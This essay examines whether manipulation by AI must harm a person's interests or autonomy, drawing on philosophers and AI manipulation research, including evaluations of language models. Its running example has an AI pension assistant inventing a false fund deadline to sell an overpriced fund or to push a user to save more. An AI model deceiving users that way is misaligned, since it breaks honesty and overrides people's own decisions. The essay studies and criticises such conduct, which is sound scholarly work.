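# Harm to Interests and Harm to Autonomy as Conditions for Manipulation by AI

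## Two kinds of harm and four cases

Manipulation is getting people to believe, want or do something without using honest reasons or force. Familiar examples are the guilt trip, the sales pitch with an invented deadline and the friend who sulks until he gets his way. The word usually implies blame. AI systems can use some of the same tactics, and hundreds of millions of people now interact with AI-generated content every day, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), a research review that more than 100 experts helped guide.

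Writers disagree about whether manipulation must harm its target. Some hold that influence is manipulation only if it leaves the target worse off. Others hold that it is manipulation only if it damages the target's self-governance, whatever it does to their health or finances. A third group defines manipulation by how the influencer acts, whether that is a person, an organisation or an AI system, and requires neither kind of harm. The choice of definition affects what a company looks for when it tests its chatbot for manipulation, and what a legislature prohibits when it bans manipulation.

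### Persuasion, coercion and deception

Philosophers usually place manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion. Rational persuasion gives people evidence and arguments, which they can weigh and reject. Coercion changes people's options. A mugger, for example, leaves his victim's reasoning intact but makes every alternative to handing over the wallet terrible. Manipulation typically leaves the options alone and interferes with how people choose between them. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised by Robert Noggle in March 2026) quotes the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals".

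Manipulation has no sharp border with either coercion or rational persuasion. Nagging and emotional blackmail make refusing unpleasant, so some philosophers treat manipulation as pressure that stops short of coercion. In one of their examples, a patient who isn't convinced he needs a drug takes it because his doctor will plainly be upset if he refuses. He could refuse, but it would be awkward. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to lungs work on feelings and may tell a smoker nothing new, yet they are not obviously manipulative. It is therefore too broad to define manipulation as everything that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

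Work on AI often classifies influence a little differently. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) use "persuasion" for any influence on belief or action that a person could in theory resist, and divide it into rational persuasion and manipulation. They define an AI system's output as manipulative if it is likely to change or reinforce someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. They concede that the two are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite sound health research and shame the client's body in the same session.

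Deception, which means causing someone to hold a false belief, is on this account a special case of manipulation. The political theorist Robert Goodin tied the two more tightly, defining manipulation as power exercised deceptively and against the target's "putative will", the decision the target would have made without the interference. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, doubts that all manipulation is deceptive. People often cite the "Daisy" advertisement of the 1964 American election, which showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion, as a model of manipulation. It played on fear, but it is difficult to find deception in it. A child who nags for an ice cream is another example, since the child hides nothing.

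People also use the word "manipulation" for acts that need not affect the target's mind. Noggle retells a case from the philosopher Joel Rudinow in which a man, refused a bed at a psychiatric clinic, climbs a water tower so that the police will bring him back and the clinic will have to take him. The police come to believe something false, which Noggle calls psychological manipulation. The admitting officer believes nothing false and reasons well, but about a situation the man has rigged, and Noggle calls this situational manipulation. Psychological manipulation most clearly threatens self-governance, and the dispute about harm is mostly about this kind.

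### What manipulation is and why it is wrong

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two easily confused questions about manipulation. The identification question is which forms of influence are manipulative. The evaluation question is whether manipulation is always wrong and, when it is wrong, why.

Harm can matter to whether an act counts as manipulation, which is the identification question, or to whether manipulation is wrong, which is the evaluation question. Someone might hold that tricking a man into a good decision is not manipulation, because he benefited. Someone else might call it manipulation but see nothing wrong with it, for the same reason. The two would approve of the same acts but disagree about what to call them. So an argument that manipulation can be wrong without making anyone worse off does not, by itself, show what belongs in the definition.

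How we define manipulation and how wrong we take it to be constrain each other. If manipulation were every influence besides rational persuasion and coercion, and were also always wrong, then nobody could legitimately influence anybody except by argument, which few people accept. A common position is that manipulation is *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it always counts against an act but other considerations can outweigh it. An interrogator who tricks a captured terrorist into revealing where the bomb is may be justified, yet on this view he should still have preferred an honest method if one would have worked. A weaker position is that manipulation is only presumptively wrong, in which case the presumption may lapse in the terrorist's case and leave nothing to regret. Some definitions partly settle whether manipulation is wrong by including a moral term such as "improper". *Online manipulation*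 (Jongepier and Klenk, 2022) sets out the case for and against treating the concept as moral in this way.

### Interests, autonomy and the harm to each

A person's interests, or welfare, are how well life goes for that person. Theories of welfare fall roughly into three families. Hedonists hold that only pleasure and suffering ultimately matter. Preference theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that people get what they want, though they often count only informed wants. Objective-list theorists name goods, such as health, friendship and knowledge, that improve a life whether or not the person wants or enjoys them. The three often agree, for example that poverty in old age is bad. They can disagree about a chatbot that talks someone out of an ambition to write novels and leaves him contented. A hedonist may call that a benefit, an objective-list theorist who values achievement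 may call it a loss, and a preference theorist has to decide whether the old wants or the new ones count. Some objective lists also include autonomy itself. On those lists, damage to self-governance is already a loss of welfare, and the remaining question is whether the person is worse off on balance.

Autonomy, or self-governance, means forming beliefs, preferences and choices through one's own reasoning and values. Philosophers often add that it takes some critical self-reflection, the ability to step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. Influence can damage a single choice or the capacity to choose. A shopper who buys a coat because of a false "last one left" notice has made one impaired choice, but her ability to choose is unchanged. Gaslighting weakens that ability by making people doubt their own judgement and rely on the manipulator's, which also affects decisions the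 manipulator never thought about. AI companions raise a similar worry. Bengio and colleagues cite several studies in which products that developers had optimised for engagement could foster psychological dependence.

Manipulation can also impair a single choice while increasing the person's capacity for autonomy over the following years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that sharpens her critical reflection and opens new careers to her. Anyone who says that manipulation damages autonomy therefore has to specify the period they mean.

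AI researchers tend to use a different pair of terms, process harm and outcome harm. Process harm lies in how someone was influenced, regardless of the result, while outcome harm lies in what the person came to believe, do or suffer. El-Sayed and colleagues, who proposed the distinction for AI persuasion, hold that rational persuasion does no process harm but can still lead to outcome harm. For example, an AI system might give someone good reasons to eat a healthier diet, and that person might then develop an eating disorder. The same advice to track calories may help one user reach a healthy weight but lead an underweight user to lose more. On their account, manipulation always does process harm and may also do outcome harm.

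Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) use the distinction in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, which reports Google DeepMind's experiments on its own model. In their view, outcome harm also requires that the manipulation change what the target believes or does, and that this change be against the target's self-interest.

Process harm is usually harm to autonomy, and outcome harm is usually harm to the target's interests. But an outcome can also hurt a bystander, as when an AI system manipulates someone into attacking another person. El-Sayed and colleagues also list damage to autonomy among the possible outcomes of persuasion, which makes sense because the target can be left with a lasting loss of the ability to decide for themselves. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses harm as one of four axes for describing AI manipulation,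 along with incentives, intent and covertness. It remarks that even beneficial manipulation could be called harmful because it overrides autonomy or rational deliberation. The phrase "harmless manipulation" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies what is left unharmed.

### Maya's pension

Maya has a workplace pension but has never read its terms. She asks an AI assistant how much to pay in and where to invest the money. The four cases below are ways the conversation might turn out.

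- Case A: The assistant tells her that a certain fund closes to new savers on Friday. There is no such deadline. The fund has high charges and the assistant is trying to sell it. Maya hurries in, and she ends up poorer.
- Case B: The assistant tells her that Friday is the last day for raising her contributions. In fact she can raise them at any time, but she keeps putting it off, and the assistant invents the date to make her save more. She does, and she ends up better off.
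- Case C: The assistant gives her an accurate and balanced account of the funds on offer, including what she could lose. She thinks it over and chooses a risky one. It loses money.
- Case D: The assistant gives her accurate reasons, as in Case C. She chooses, and she gains.

"Poorer" and "better off" are relative to how things would have gone without the assistant's influence. Money stands in for Maya's interests as a whole, so in Case B the comfort she gains later outweighs what she gives up now. In Cases A and B the false date cuts her thinking short and gives her a bad reason to act. This impairs one choice but not her general capacity to choose. In Case C, the word "balanced" matters because an assistant that told her only the true things in the risky fund's favour would be cherry-picking, which El-Sayed and colleagues include among the features that contribute to harmful persuasion.

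Suppose now that harm to interests, damage to autonomy, or some combination of them were the whole definition of manipulation. The verdicts would be these:

| What makes influence manipulation | Case A: false deadline, loss | Case B: false deadline, gain | Case C: accurate reasons, loss | Case D: accurate reasons, gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to interests only | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Damage to autonomy only | Yes | Yes | No | No |
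| Both required | Yes | No | No | No |
| Either sufficient | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Cases A and D are uncontroversial. Case C is hard to accept as manipulation, because the assistant did the same thing as in Case D and only the market behaved differently. Harm to interests is therefore a poor definition of manipulation on its own, and "either sufficient" fails for the same reason. Replacing actual harm with likely harm would clear the assistant in Case C if the fund was a sensible bet, but honest advice about a bad bet would then count as manipulation even when the bet paid off.

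Harm to interests could still plausibly be *part* of the definition. Under the interests condition, influence is manipulation *only if* it harms the target's interests or is likely to. This rules out Case B, where the assistant lies to Maya and she is better off for it. It doesn't make Case C manipulation, since something else about the influence may also be required. The autonomy condition is the parallel claim about self-governance. Once Case C is excluded, a definition that requires only harm to autonomy and one that requires both harms give different results only in Case B.

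The remaining answer is that manipulation requires neither kind of harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Klenk holds that manipulators influence people while disregarding whether their method reveals reasons to the target. A variant of Case A shows how this differs from the autonomy condition. The assistant invents the same deadline, but Maya ignores it, takes a fortnight to think and picks the fund she would have picked anyway. She has lost no money and her choice is her own. If manipulation requires harm to her interests or autonomy, the assistant has at most tried to manipulate her, but if manipulation is a matter of conduct, the assistant has acted just as manipulatively as when she hurried.

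Process harm, as researchers measure it, is closer to this third answer than its name suggests. Akbulut and colleagues write that attempts at manipulation can harm people regardless of their impact, and they measure process harm by how often manipulative cues appear in the model's messages. That count would be the same whether Maya panicked or shrugged, because it depends only on what the assistant did, not on whether her self-governance suffered.

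## Whether the definition should contain a moral judgement

A moralised definition of manipulation includes a moral term, so applying it requires first judging whether the influence is right or wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "wrongful influence other than coercion", which has the same form as defining murder as wrongful homicide. A descriptive definition leaves that judgement until later. *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen, 2025) quotes Allen Wood's descriptive definition, that manipulation "influences people's choices in ways that circumvent or subvert their rational decision-making processes". Philosophers of coercion make the same distinction. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* calls a theory moralised if it requires a normative judgement before anyone can tell that coercion is happening.

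Some accounts fall in between. Claudia Mills reserves the word "manipulation" for "a subset of morally problematic actions", specifically some that change how a person sees a choice rather than the options themselves. Marcia Baron describes manipulativeness as a vice, an excess in how much, by what means and for what ends someone seeks to influence others. Someone who won't try to stop a friend from driving home drunk is at the opposite extreme. To apply Baron's account we need to know how much influence would have been right, so it contains a moral judgement even without the word "wrong". It would also be too broad as a definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone who keeps pressing good arguments on a friend who has asked him to stop influences her too much without manipulating her.

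### Reasons to include a moral term

The main argument for including a moral judgement in the definition is that it matches how people talk. Telling a colleague that she manipulated a client is normally a criticism. Gorin (2014) observes in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* that people typically understand the concept "in a highly moralized manner". Jongepier and Klenk discuss whether manipulation is a thick concept, meaning one that both describes and evaluates. Calling someone kind, for example, means saying that he cares about other people and that this is good. Calling something manipulation might likewise both identify a particular kind of influence and condemn it.

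A moral term also keeps harmless influence out of the definition. A job applicant who wears a smart suit and a customer who smiles at a clerk to get better service both influence someone without giving reasons, yet hardly anyone would call them manipulative. A definition that requires wrongfulness excludes both cases, so nobody has to identify how they differ psychologically from a salesman's trick.

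### Reasons to leave it out

Wood mainly objects that including a moral judgement in the definition makes "manipulation" less useful for explaining why something is wrong. If "manipulative" means "wrongfully influential", then saying that a social media feed is wrong because it is manipulative amounts to saying that its influence is wrong because it is wrong. A thick concept explains a little more, since part of it describes the feed. Wood would rather have words like "manipulation" and "coercion" refer to objective facts, which people can then cite as reasons to condemn or approve an act.

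People also sometimes praise manipulation. In another of Wood's examples, a politician at a rally skilfully manipulates a heckler into silence instead of having security remove him, and we may well applaud. But Jongepier and Klenk point out that manipulation could be bad by definition and still be permissible when there are strong enough reasons for it. The heckler case therefore counts against defining manipulation as wrong all things considered, but not against defining it as wrong to some extent.

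To refute the weaker claim, critics need manipulation that isn't wrong at all. Cohen thinks ordinary life is full of it. For example, a father tells his small daughter, who refuses to dress, that beating him at getting dressed will show she is "truly a grown up". In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen argues that no wrong-making feature, such as deception or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case, and that manipulation often works as a "social lubricant" without which people would cooperate less well. The first point doesn't show that some manipulation isn't wrong, because every case might be wrong for one reason or another even if no single reason covers them all. A defender of the moralised definition can also deny that the father's trick is manipulation. The two sides partly disagree about which cases are manipulation, so neither can treat its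 own list of examples as neutral evidence.

The practical objection seems stronger. Suppose a company pays two people to label conversations as manipulative or not, and both read Case B, in which the assistant invents a deadline and Maya ends up with a better pension. They agree that the deadline was false, made her hurry and left her better off, but only one of them thinks it is fine to lie to help someone save. Under a moralised definition, they must label the conversation differently even though they agree on what happened. The company would have to give its labellers a moral theory first, or train its classifier on whatever moral views they happened to hold.

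### How much descriptive definitions cover

It is hard to stop a definition of manipulation from covering nearly all influence unless it contains a moral term. If manipulation is influence that bypasses reason, for example, then influencing someone with a smart suit or a friendly pat on the shoulder is manipulation. Cohen extends the problem to language. "Go on, do as you said!" can be a command, a plea or a sneer, depending on tone and manner, which the listener doesn't assess as an argument. If tone counts as bypassing reason, all speech is manipulation.

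Carroll and colleagues report a proposal to classify all intentional influence as manipulative, whether or not it does harm. They trace it to Krueger and colleagues (2020) and Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021). The definition is deliberately broad so that nobody has to decide which changes in a user are bad. But it makes all four versions of Maya's conversation manipulative, including Case D, where the assistant gives her accurate reasons and she benefits.

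Carroll and colleagues object to the broad definition with the example of a tutoring system. The system uses reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward, to choose the order of maths exercises that teaches students most. Its reward depends on what students come to believe about mathematics, so it has an incentive to change those beliefs, and it would be useless if it didn't act on that incentive. Students may even have asked for the influence. Even as a first filter for deciding which systems to inspect, the definition would exclude very little, because almost any AI system that deals with people influences them.

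Narrower descriptive definitions exclude the tutor, for instance by requiring that the influence make the target's thinking worse. They then need a standard for how good the thinking should be. For the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, influence is manipulative insofar as it doesn't "sufficiently" engage people's ability to reflect and deliberate. Cohen takes "sufficiently" to refer to prevailing norms, which explains why the suit is acceptable at a job interview. This reading keeps the definition descriptive, because an observer can report a society's norms without endorsing them. But if "sufficiently" means "as much as the influencer ought to", the definition contains a moral judgement. The choice between these readings matters especially for AI systems, because people have had only a few years to develop norms for talking to them.

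### Definitions written for AI

Definitions of manipulation for AI contain few openly moral words, but several of their clauses depend on a judgement about what is good or acceptable. In 2021, Kenton and colleagues published an early definition for AI systems that act through language. As Carroll and colleagues summarise it, the human's response must benefit the AI system, and the influence must bypass the human's rational deliberation, involve a faulty mental state, or have repercussions for the human.

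The benefit clause is the most factual. Kenton and colleagues proposed checking it against the system's objective function, the quantity that training increases. Carroll and colleagues reply that researchers must examine the whole training setup, because a model may also learn to manipulate by imitating its training text. The clause also doesn't distinguish selfish from benevolent influence. If developers reward Maya's assistant for raising users' savings, it "benefits" in Case B just as an assistant rewarded for sales does in Case A.

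The remaining clauses all need a standard:

- **Bypassed deliberation.** A pat on the shoulder bypasses deliberation too, so someone has to decide which influences ought to go through it.
- **Faulty mental state.** A false belief about a date is faulty as a matter of fact. Guilt is harder. If a chatbot makes a man feel guilty for how he treated his brother, the guilt is faulty only if he did nothing wrong, and whoever applies the clause must settle that moral question first. Noggle has suggested that inducing guilt over a clearly immoral act doesn't seem manipulative. Cohen answers that people can rub in even deserved guilt manipulatively.
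- **Repercussions.** "If you don't accept that job offer, I will leave you" can be a fair warning, emotional pressure or a threat. Cohen uses the sentence to show that the wording alone doesn't tell us which. Part of the answer may be what the speaker has a right to do.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledged that their definition was broad and might wrongly include a story that plays on the emotions. The definition joins its conditions with "or", so it also groups together influences that may have little in common. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024), a blog post, argues that such definitions give no reason to expect the same moral verdict on everything they cover. This is a difficulty for a law or policy that bans all manipulation.

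The four axes that Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2023 keep factual and evaluative questions further apart. An incentive exists if influencing people raises the system's reward in training. Researchers can look for one by drawing a causal diagram and checking whether a path from the system's actions to its reward runs through the user's beliefs or preferences. A system has intent, roughly, if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. Without the intent axis, a system could count as manipulating if it hit on a covert and harmful tactic once while trying actions at random. Incentives and intent are difficult to measure, but researchers can assess both without judging whether the influence is good.

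Covertness, the third axis, is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Users are always ignorant of something, so somebody has to decide whether it matters that they don't know how developers trained the system, how it reaches decisions or that it is operating at all. Carroll and colleagues doubt that one answer will fit every context. If the answer depends on what users are entitled to know, covertness contains a moral judgement too.

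Carroll and colleagues single out harm as the value-laden axis. Calling a change in someone's beliefs harmful requires a view about which changes are bad. Comparing the result with a baseline doesn't remove the problem, because someone has to choose the baseline. For a recommender system, the baseline might be how users' preferences would have shifted without it, but "without it" could mean random recommendations, a competitor's system or no platform at all. And if users would have become more polarised by themselves, a system that leaves them equally polarised isn't obviously harmless. They expect any line between harmful and harmless shifts to be "politically fraught" in realistic settings.

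Google DeepMind's 2026 study doesn't build on either of these proposals. It used the framework that El-Sayed and colleagues published in 2024, which, unlike Kenton and colleagues' definition, doesn't require a benefit to the AI system. Under this framework, an output is manipulative if it exploits biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. Evaluators can check misrepresentation against the facts. "Exploits" is less clear, since a textbook that highlights its key sentences also relies on readers' tendency to notice whatever stands out. The clause about degraded decision-making distinguishes the textbook from a trick, but applying it requires a standard of good reasoning, which is evaluative but not moral. The two labellers who disagreed about lying for Maya's benefit could both apply this standard and agree that the false date made her reasoning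 worse.

Akbulut and colleagues use "harmful manipulation" and "manipulation" interchangeably. They count the attempt to subvert someone's deliberation as a harm in itself, so manipulation is harmful in their sense even when it leaves no one worse off. Maya's assistant therefore commits harmful manipulation in Case B even though Maya gains. The step from "subverts deliberation" to "harmful" is a value judgement. Cohen, who denies that manipulation is bad even *pro tanto*, would dispute it, and researchers cannot settle that disagreement by counting manipulative messages.

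### A descriptive core with a separate verdict

One compromise is to define manipulation descriptively and then judge whether the assistant acted wrongly. If the core definition is influence that cuts short the target's thinking by giving them false information, cases A and B are manipulation and cases C and D are not.

This solves the labelling problem, because people with different ethics can agree on what to call the false deadline. It also means that being manipulative can be a reason to condemn something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a definition can still account for the word's bad reputation by linking manipulation to a feature, such as deception, that we already have reason to dislike. A company could then use one definition both in a rule that forbids its assistant from ever inventing deadlines and in a policy that compensates only customers who lost money.

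The compromise leaves the moral question about Case B open, because the label fits equally well whichever way that question is answered. Suppose an honest reminder would have got Maya to save just as much. The assistant then had a reason to prefer the reminder if manipulation is always wrong to some extent, but not if manipulation is only presumptively wrong and her gain cancels the presumption.

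It also doesn't tell us what would make the act wrong. Massimo Renzo argues that someone who manipulates you for your own good still imposes an end on you, namely your happiness. On that view, the assistant wronged Maya by deciding for her. Gibert (2023), in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, notes that most philosophers expect to identify what makes manipulation wrong without using moral terms. She argues instead that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some independent right. We would then have to ask whether Maya has a right to true information about her pension, and describing how the false date affected her thinking wouldn't answer that.

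The content of the core is also still open. It could include a harm clause and remain descriptive in the relevant sense, because judging that someone is worse off doesn't imply that anyone did wrong. A shopkeeper who loses customers to a better shop across the road is worse off, but nobody has wronged him. If the core requires harm to the target's interests, Case B isn't manipulation, even though the assistant told the same lie as in Case A. If it requires only damage to self-governance, Case B is manipulation, and whether the lie was justified is a separate question.

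## Harm to interests as the condition

The interests condition makes harm to the target part of the definition of manipulation. But "harm" here can mean harm that happened, harm that was likely, harm the influencer wanted, or harm that influence of that kind usually causes. In three of the four cases about Maya's pension, whether the influence counts as manipulation depends on which meaning is used.

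### Four versions of the condition

The simplest version requires that the target actually end up worse off. Pensions take decades to pay out, so nobody could tell until Maya retired whether the assistant had manipulated her. The verdict also depends on luck. If the overpriced fund in Case A happened to do very well, the assistant's lie would no longer count as manipulation, even though the assistant would have done nothing differently.

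A version that requires expected harm avoids both problems. Under this version, an influence meets the condition if, on the information available at the time, it was likely to leave the target worse off. The lie in Case A then meets the condition whatever the market does. The version must still specify whose information matters, because a careless assistant may expect a gain where a competent adviser would expect a loss.

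Requiring intended harm is stricter, because few manipulators want to harm their targets. The assistant's goal in Case A is to sell a fund, and Maya's loss is a side effect. The assistant meets this version of the condition only if knowingly accepting her loss counts as intending it.

The last version, typical harm, requires only that influence of that kind usually leaves people worse off, whether or not it did in this case. The table shows when influence meets each version. Meeting one is not enough to make the influence manipulation.

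| Harm required | Case A: false deadline, loss | Case A, but Maya ignores the deadline | Case B: false deadline, gain | Case C: accurate reasons, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | Met | Not met | Not met | Met |
| Expected | Met | Met | Not met | Not met if the fund was a sensible bet |
| Intended | Depends on whether accepting a loss is intending it | Same as Case A | Not met | Not met |
| Typical | Met | Met | Met | Not met |

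### Barnhill's definition

The philosopher Anne Barnhill published the most careful version of this condition in 2014. In the definition quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, manipulation means directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that she falls short of ideals for those states "in ways typically not in her self-interest" or likely to be against her self-interest in the present context.

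The part about ideals comes from Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996), which compares a manipulator to someone adjusting another person's "psychological levers". The ideals are standards for how those levers should be set, such as that beliefs should be true and emotions should suit the situation. Barnhill's *You’re Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, the workshop draft that preceded the 2014 chapter, illustrates the idea with the smell of baking. A homeowner who bakes cookies before an open house manipulates the buyers, because a pleasant smell is a poor reason to buy a house, but a bakery that puts its cookies in an open window doesn't manipulate anyone, because the smell is a good reason to buy a cookie.

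Barnhill added the part about self-interest because she found Noggle's definition too broad. In one of her invented cases, the political adviser Karl Rove tells President George W. Bush that decisions that look tough will get him re-elected, and Bush approves torture and invades Iraq for that reason. Bush falls short of an ideal because starting a war to win an election is far too selfish. Rove knows this, but he has only given Bush advice. Barnhill contrasts this with a father who thinks his daughter should save her money and makes her feel excessively guilty about worrying her parents, until she cancels a trip to Brazil. Although Bush feels too little guilt and the daughter too much, only she seems to have been manipulated.

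The obvious repair is to require that the target fail to act in her best interests. Barnhill considers this and rejects it because of another case. A stubborn heart patient won't take his medicine until a nurse says flirtatiously, "You're not going to make me beg, are you?" Taking it is good for him, but Barnhill still thinks the nurse manipulated him. She therefore looks at how a particular way of falling short typically affects people's interests. Letting a flirtatious remark settle a medical decision is presumably a bad habit, even if it helped this patient. By contrast, people usually benefit from paying attention to their own advantage.

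The clause about the present context covers traps. Suppose Bush's controlled rivalry with Princeton graduates usually serves him well. Rove, who is secretly working for the opposing candidate, stirs it up so that voters will notice it in a debate and desert Bush. This counts as manipulation because the rivalry is likely to hurt Bush in this context.

On this definition, Case B can be manipulation even though Maya gains, because hurried decisions about money are typically bad for people. But Barnhill, unlike Noggle, doesn't regard simple lying as manipulation, so the case counts only if the assistant influences Maya through the hurry it creates, and not merely by giving her a false belief.

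In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2015) objects that Barnhill's definition leaves out influence that benefits the target, as when someone manipulates you into buying a car that you end up enjoying. The objection would succeed against the version she rejected but fails against the published one, because buying a car for bad reasons typically isn't in the buyer's interest, even if this buyer enjoys it.

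The word "typically" causes a different problem, because every influence belongs to many kinds and someone has to choose one before the definition can be applied. Maya's assistant hurried someone into a financial decision, which usually goes badly, but it also hurried someone into saving more, which usually goes well for people who save too little. What is typical could also change. If most false deadlines came from assistants that developers had trained to raise savings, hurried pension decisions might usually benefit people, and the assistant's lie in Case B might then no longer count as manipulation.

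### The welfarist argument

Sunstein also gives a welfarist argument against manipulation, meaning one that considers only how well people's lives go. It runs as follows:

1. Adults usually know their own interests best, because they have unique access to their circumstances, constraints and tastes.
2. A manipulator denies the target a fair chance to weigh the options, and so replaces her judgement with his own.
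3. The manipulator usually knows less about her life than she does, or has aims of his own.
4. Choices that result from manipulation therefore tend to serve people worse than choices they make for themselves.

Sunstein takes the first premise from John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek, who used it mainly to argue against coercion. Sunstein makes exceptions for children and for adults who lack capacity. The decision to manipulate is some evidence for the third premise, because if the assistant cared about Maya's welfare and had good reasons, we would expect it to just give them to her. Sunstein compares the self-interested manipulator to a thief. He thinks suspicion is often justified, though he accepts that there can be another explanation, such as a lack of time.

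The first premise is more plausible for people's aims and circumstances than for financial products, as Case B shows. Maya has never read her pension's terms, so the assistant may well know more than she does about funds and contribution rates. But it probably knows less about whether she wants to retire early or will soon have to support her mother.

All this supports a general rule against manipulation, but it doesn't show that every successful manipulation harms its target, let alone that harm is part of the word's meaning. Similarly, we have speed limits because fast driving tends to cause accidents, but a driver who gets home safely at twice the limit was still speeding. The rule would be of little use if driving counted as speeding only when it caused an accident.

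Sunstein accepts this limit. He imagines a benign manipulator who knows everything relevant and never makes mistakes, and concludes that welfarists should celebrate such a person, apart from any distress people feel when they learn they were manipulated. He calls the norm against manipulation a heuristic that generally works well but can lead to serious errors. *Behavioral Economics and Paternalism*, a set of lectures, likewise describes the best argument against paternalism as rule-consequentialist, meaning it defends a general rule by the rule's results. It adds that this argument depends on empirical claims that are unlikely to be true in some important contexts.

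Sunstein also leaves harm out of his own definition. *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity* (2016), a reply to critics, separates the definition from the question of what is wrong with manipulation, and uses the welfarist argument to answer only that question. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) presents the argument alongside a Kantian one about agency and dignity, and Sunstein thinks supporters of either should agree that manipulation is wrong.

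Other welfarists also don't make harm a condition of manipulation. Jonathan Baron's *A Welfarist Approach to Manipulation* (2016) defines manipulation as influence designed to prevent either good reflection, which is open-minded and serves a person's own goals, or the choice that such reflection would produce. In Case B, Maya may make the choice she would have reached by reflecting well, but the assistant still manipulates her under this definition because it invented the date to keep her from reflecting. Posner's *The Law, Economics, and Psychology of Manipulation* (2016) argues that the law should offer no remedy for manipulation that causes no harm, just as it offers none for harmless fraud. This claim about remedies presupposes that harmless manipulation exists.

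### Manipulation without harm, and harm without manipulation

A failed attempt, as when Maya ignores the deadline, is a weak counterexample to the version that requires actual harm. Barnhill treats "manipulate" as a success verb, and a definition of manipulation need not cover attempts, just as a definition of murder need not cover attempted murder. Developers testing a chatbot would still want to detect attempts, and for that they would need a version that requires only expected or typical harm.

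Successful manipulation that harms nobody is harder to explain away. Gorin's working draft *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation* borrows an example from the philosopher Carol Rovane. Someone knows that you take your umbrella whenever your housemates take theirs. To amuse himself, he removes every umbrella but yours from the stand, and you take yours because you wrongly conclude that your housemates have taken theirs. The trick works, and at worst you carry an umbrella on a dry day.

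Gorin argues that manipulation need not harm the person manipulated, though he can see why people connect the two. If you want a sensible person to act against her interests, you may have no good reasons to give her, so you manipulate her instead. But people also act against their own interests without being manipulated, and manipulation can stop them. In his main example, a woman with dementia has an infection and refuses to go to hospital. She would go if her husband told her to, but he has been dead for years. Her son waits until she mistakes him for her husband, pretends that he is, and asks her to go. She agrees. Gorin thinks the son has clearly manipulated her, though he meant no harm and probably did none. He also gives the example of a cafeteria manager who arranges the food so that customers choose healthier dishes.

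The cafeteria is the less convincing example, since philosophers disagree about whether such nudges manipulate people at all. The mother's dementia may affect how strongly we object to the trick, but it doesn't make the impersonation any less manipulative. Barnhill's heart patient provides the missing example, because nothing in her description suggests that he is incompetent.

A defender of the interests condition can still insist that the son and the nurse used benevolent tricks rather than manipulation, but only by making the label depend on harm, which people don't normally treat as decisive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that showing that paternalistic nudges benefit people isn't enough to settle whether they are wrongfully manipulative. It would be enough if manipulation required harm by definition.

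Harm doesn't make honest influence manipulative either. A defender of the condition could attribute Maya's loss in Case C to bad luck, but honest influence can also cause harm that everyone foresees. Barnhill describes a father who learns that his daughter has embezzled money and keeps telling her that it was wrong and that she should return it. She feels guilty and gives it back, which leaves her poorer. Barnhill says he hasn't manipulated her, because her guilt is appropriate. By contrast, the father who talked his daughter out of going to Brazil left her better off financially, since she didn't pay for the holiday.

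Harm might matter to the concept of manipulation without being a condition for it. Cohen thinks no set of necessary and sufficient conditions captures manipulation, and that influence is more or less manipulative depending on how many of certain features it has. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of these features is an unwanted effect on the target. On this view, Maya's loss could make Case A a clearer example of manipulation than Case B while leaving both on the list.

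### Counting lost autonomy as harm

If defenders of the harm condition require expected rather than actual harm, they can handle the ignored deadline and the overpriced fund that soars. This change doesn't help with the heart patient or Case B, where the influencer correctly expects to benefit the target. To call these cases harmful, defenders have to find something that the target loses.

Autonomy may itself be one of a person's interests. Sunstein says in a footnote that a conception of welfare can include autonomy and dignity, but his own welfarist argument counts damage to them only when it affects people's experience, for example by humiliating them. On that narrower view, Maya loses nothing in Case B if she never finds out about the date. But if self-governance is good for her in itself, as some objective-list theorists hold, she loses something whether or not she finds out.

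If any loss of welfare counts as harm, even when a larger gain outweighs it, then Case B meets the interests condition, because the false date cut Maya's thinking short. But so does every other influence that damages autonomy. A definition that requires both kinds of harm then gives the same verdicts as one that requires only damage to autonomy, even in Case B. Gorin rejects the idea that manipulating someone automatically harms her, considering it an implausible stipulation. That seems too quick if a defender of the interests condition has independent reasons to count autonomy as part of welfare, but the two definitions would still give the same verdicts.

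Suppose instead that harm means being worse off on balance. The two conditions then remain distinct, but Case B is a counterexample again. We have to weigh Maya's impaired choice against her extra pension, and we can make the pension as large as we like. Unless no amount of money could make up for one hurried decision, a large enough pension will leave her better off, and the definition will again imply that the assistant did not manipulate her.

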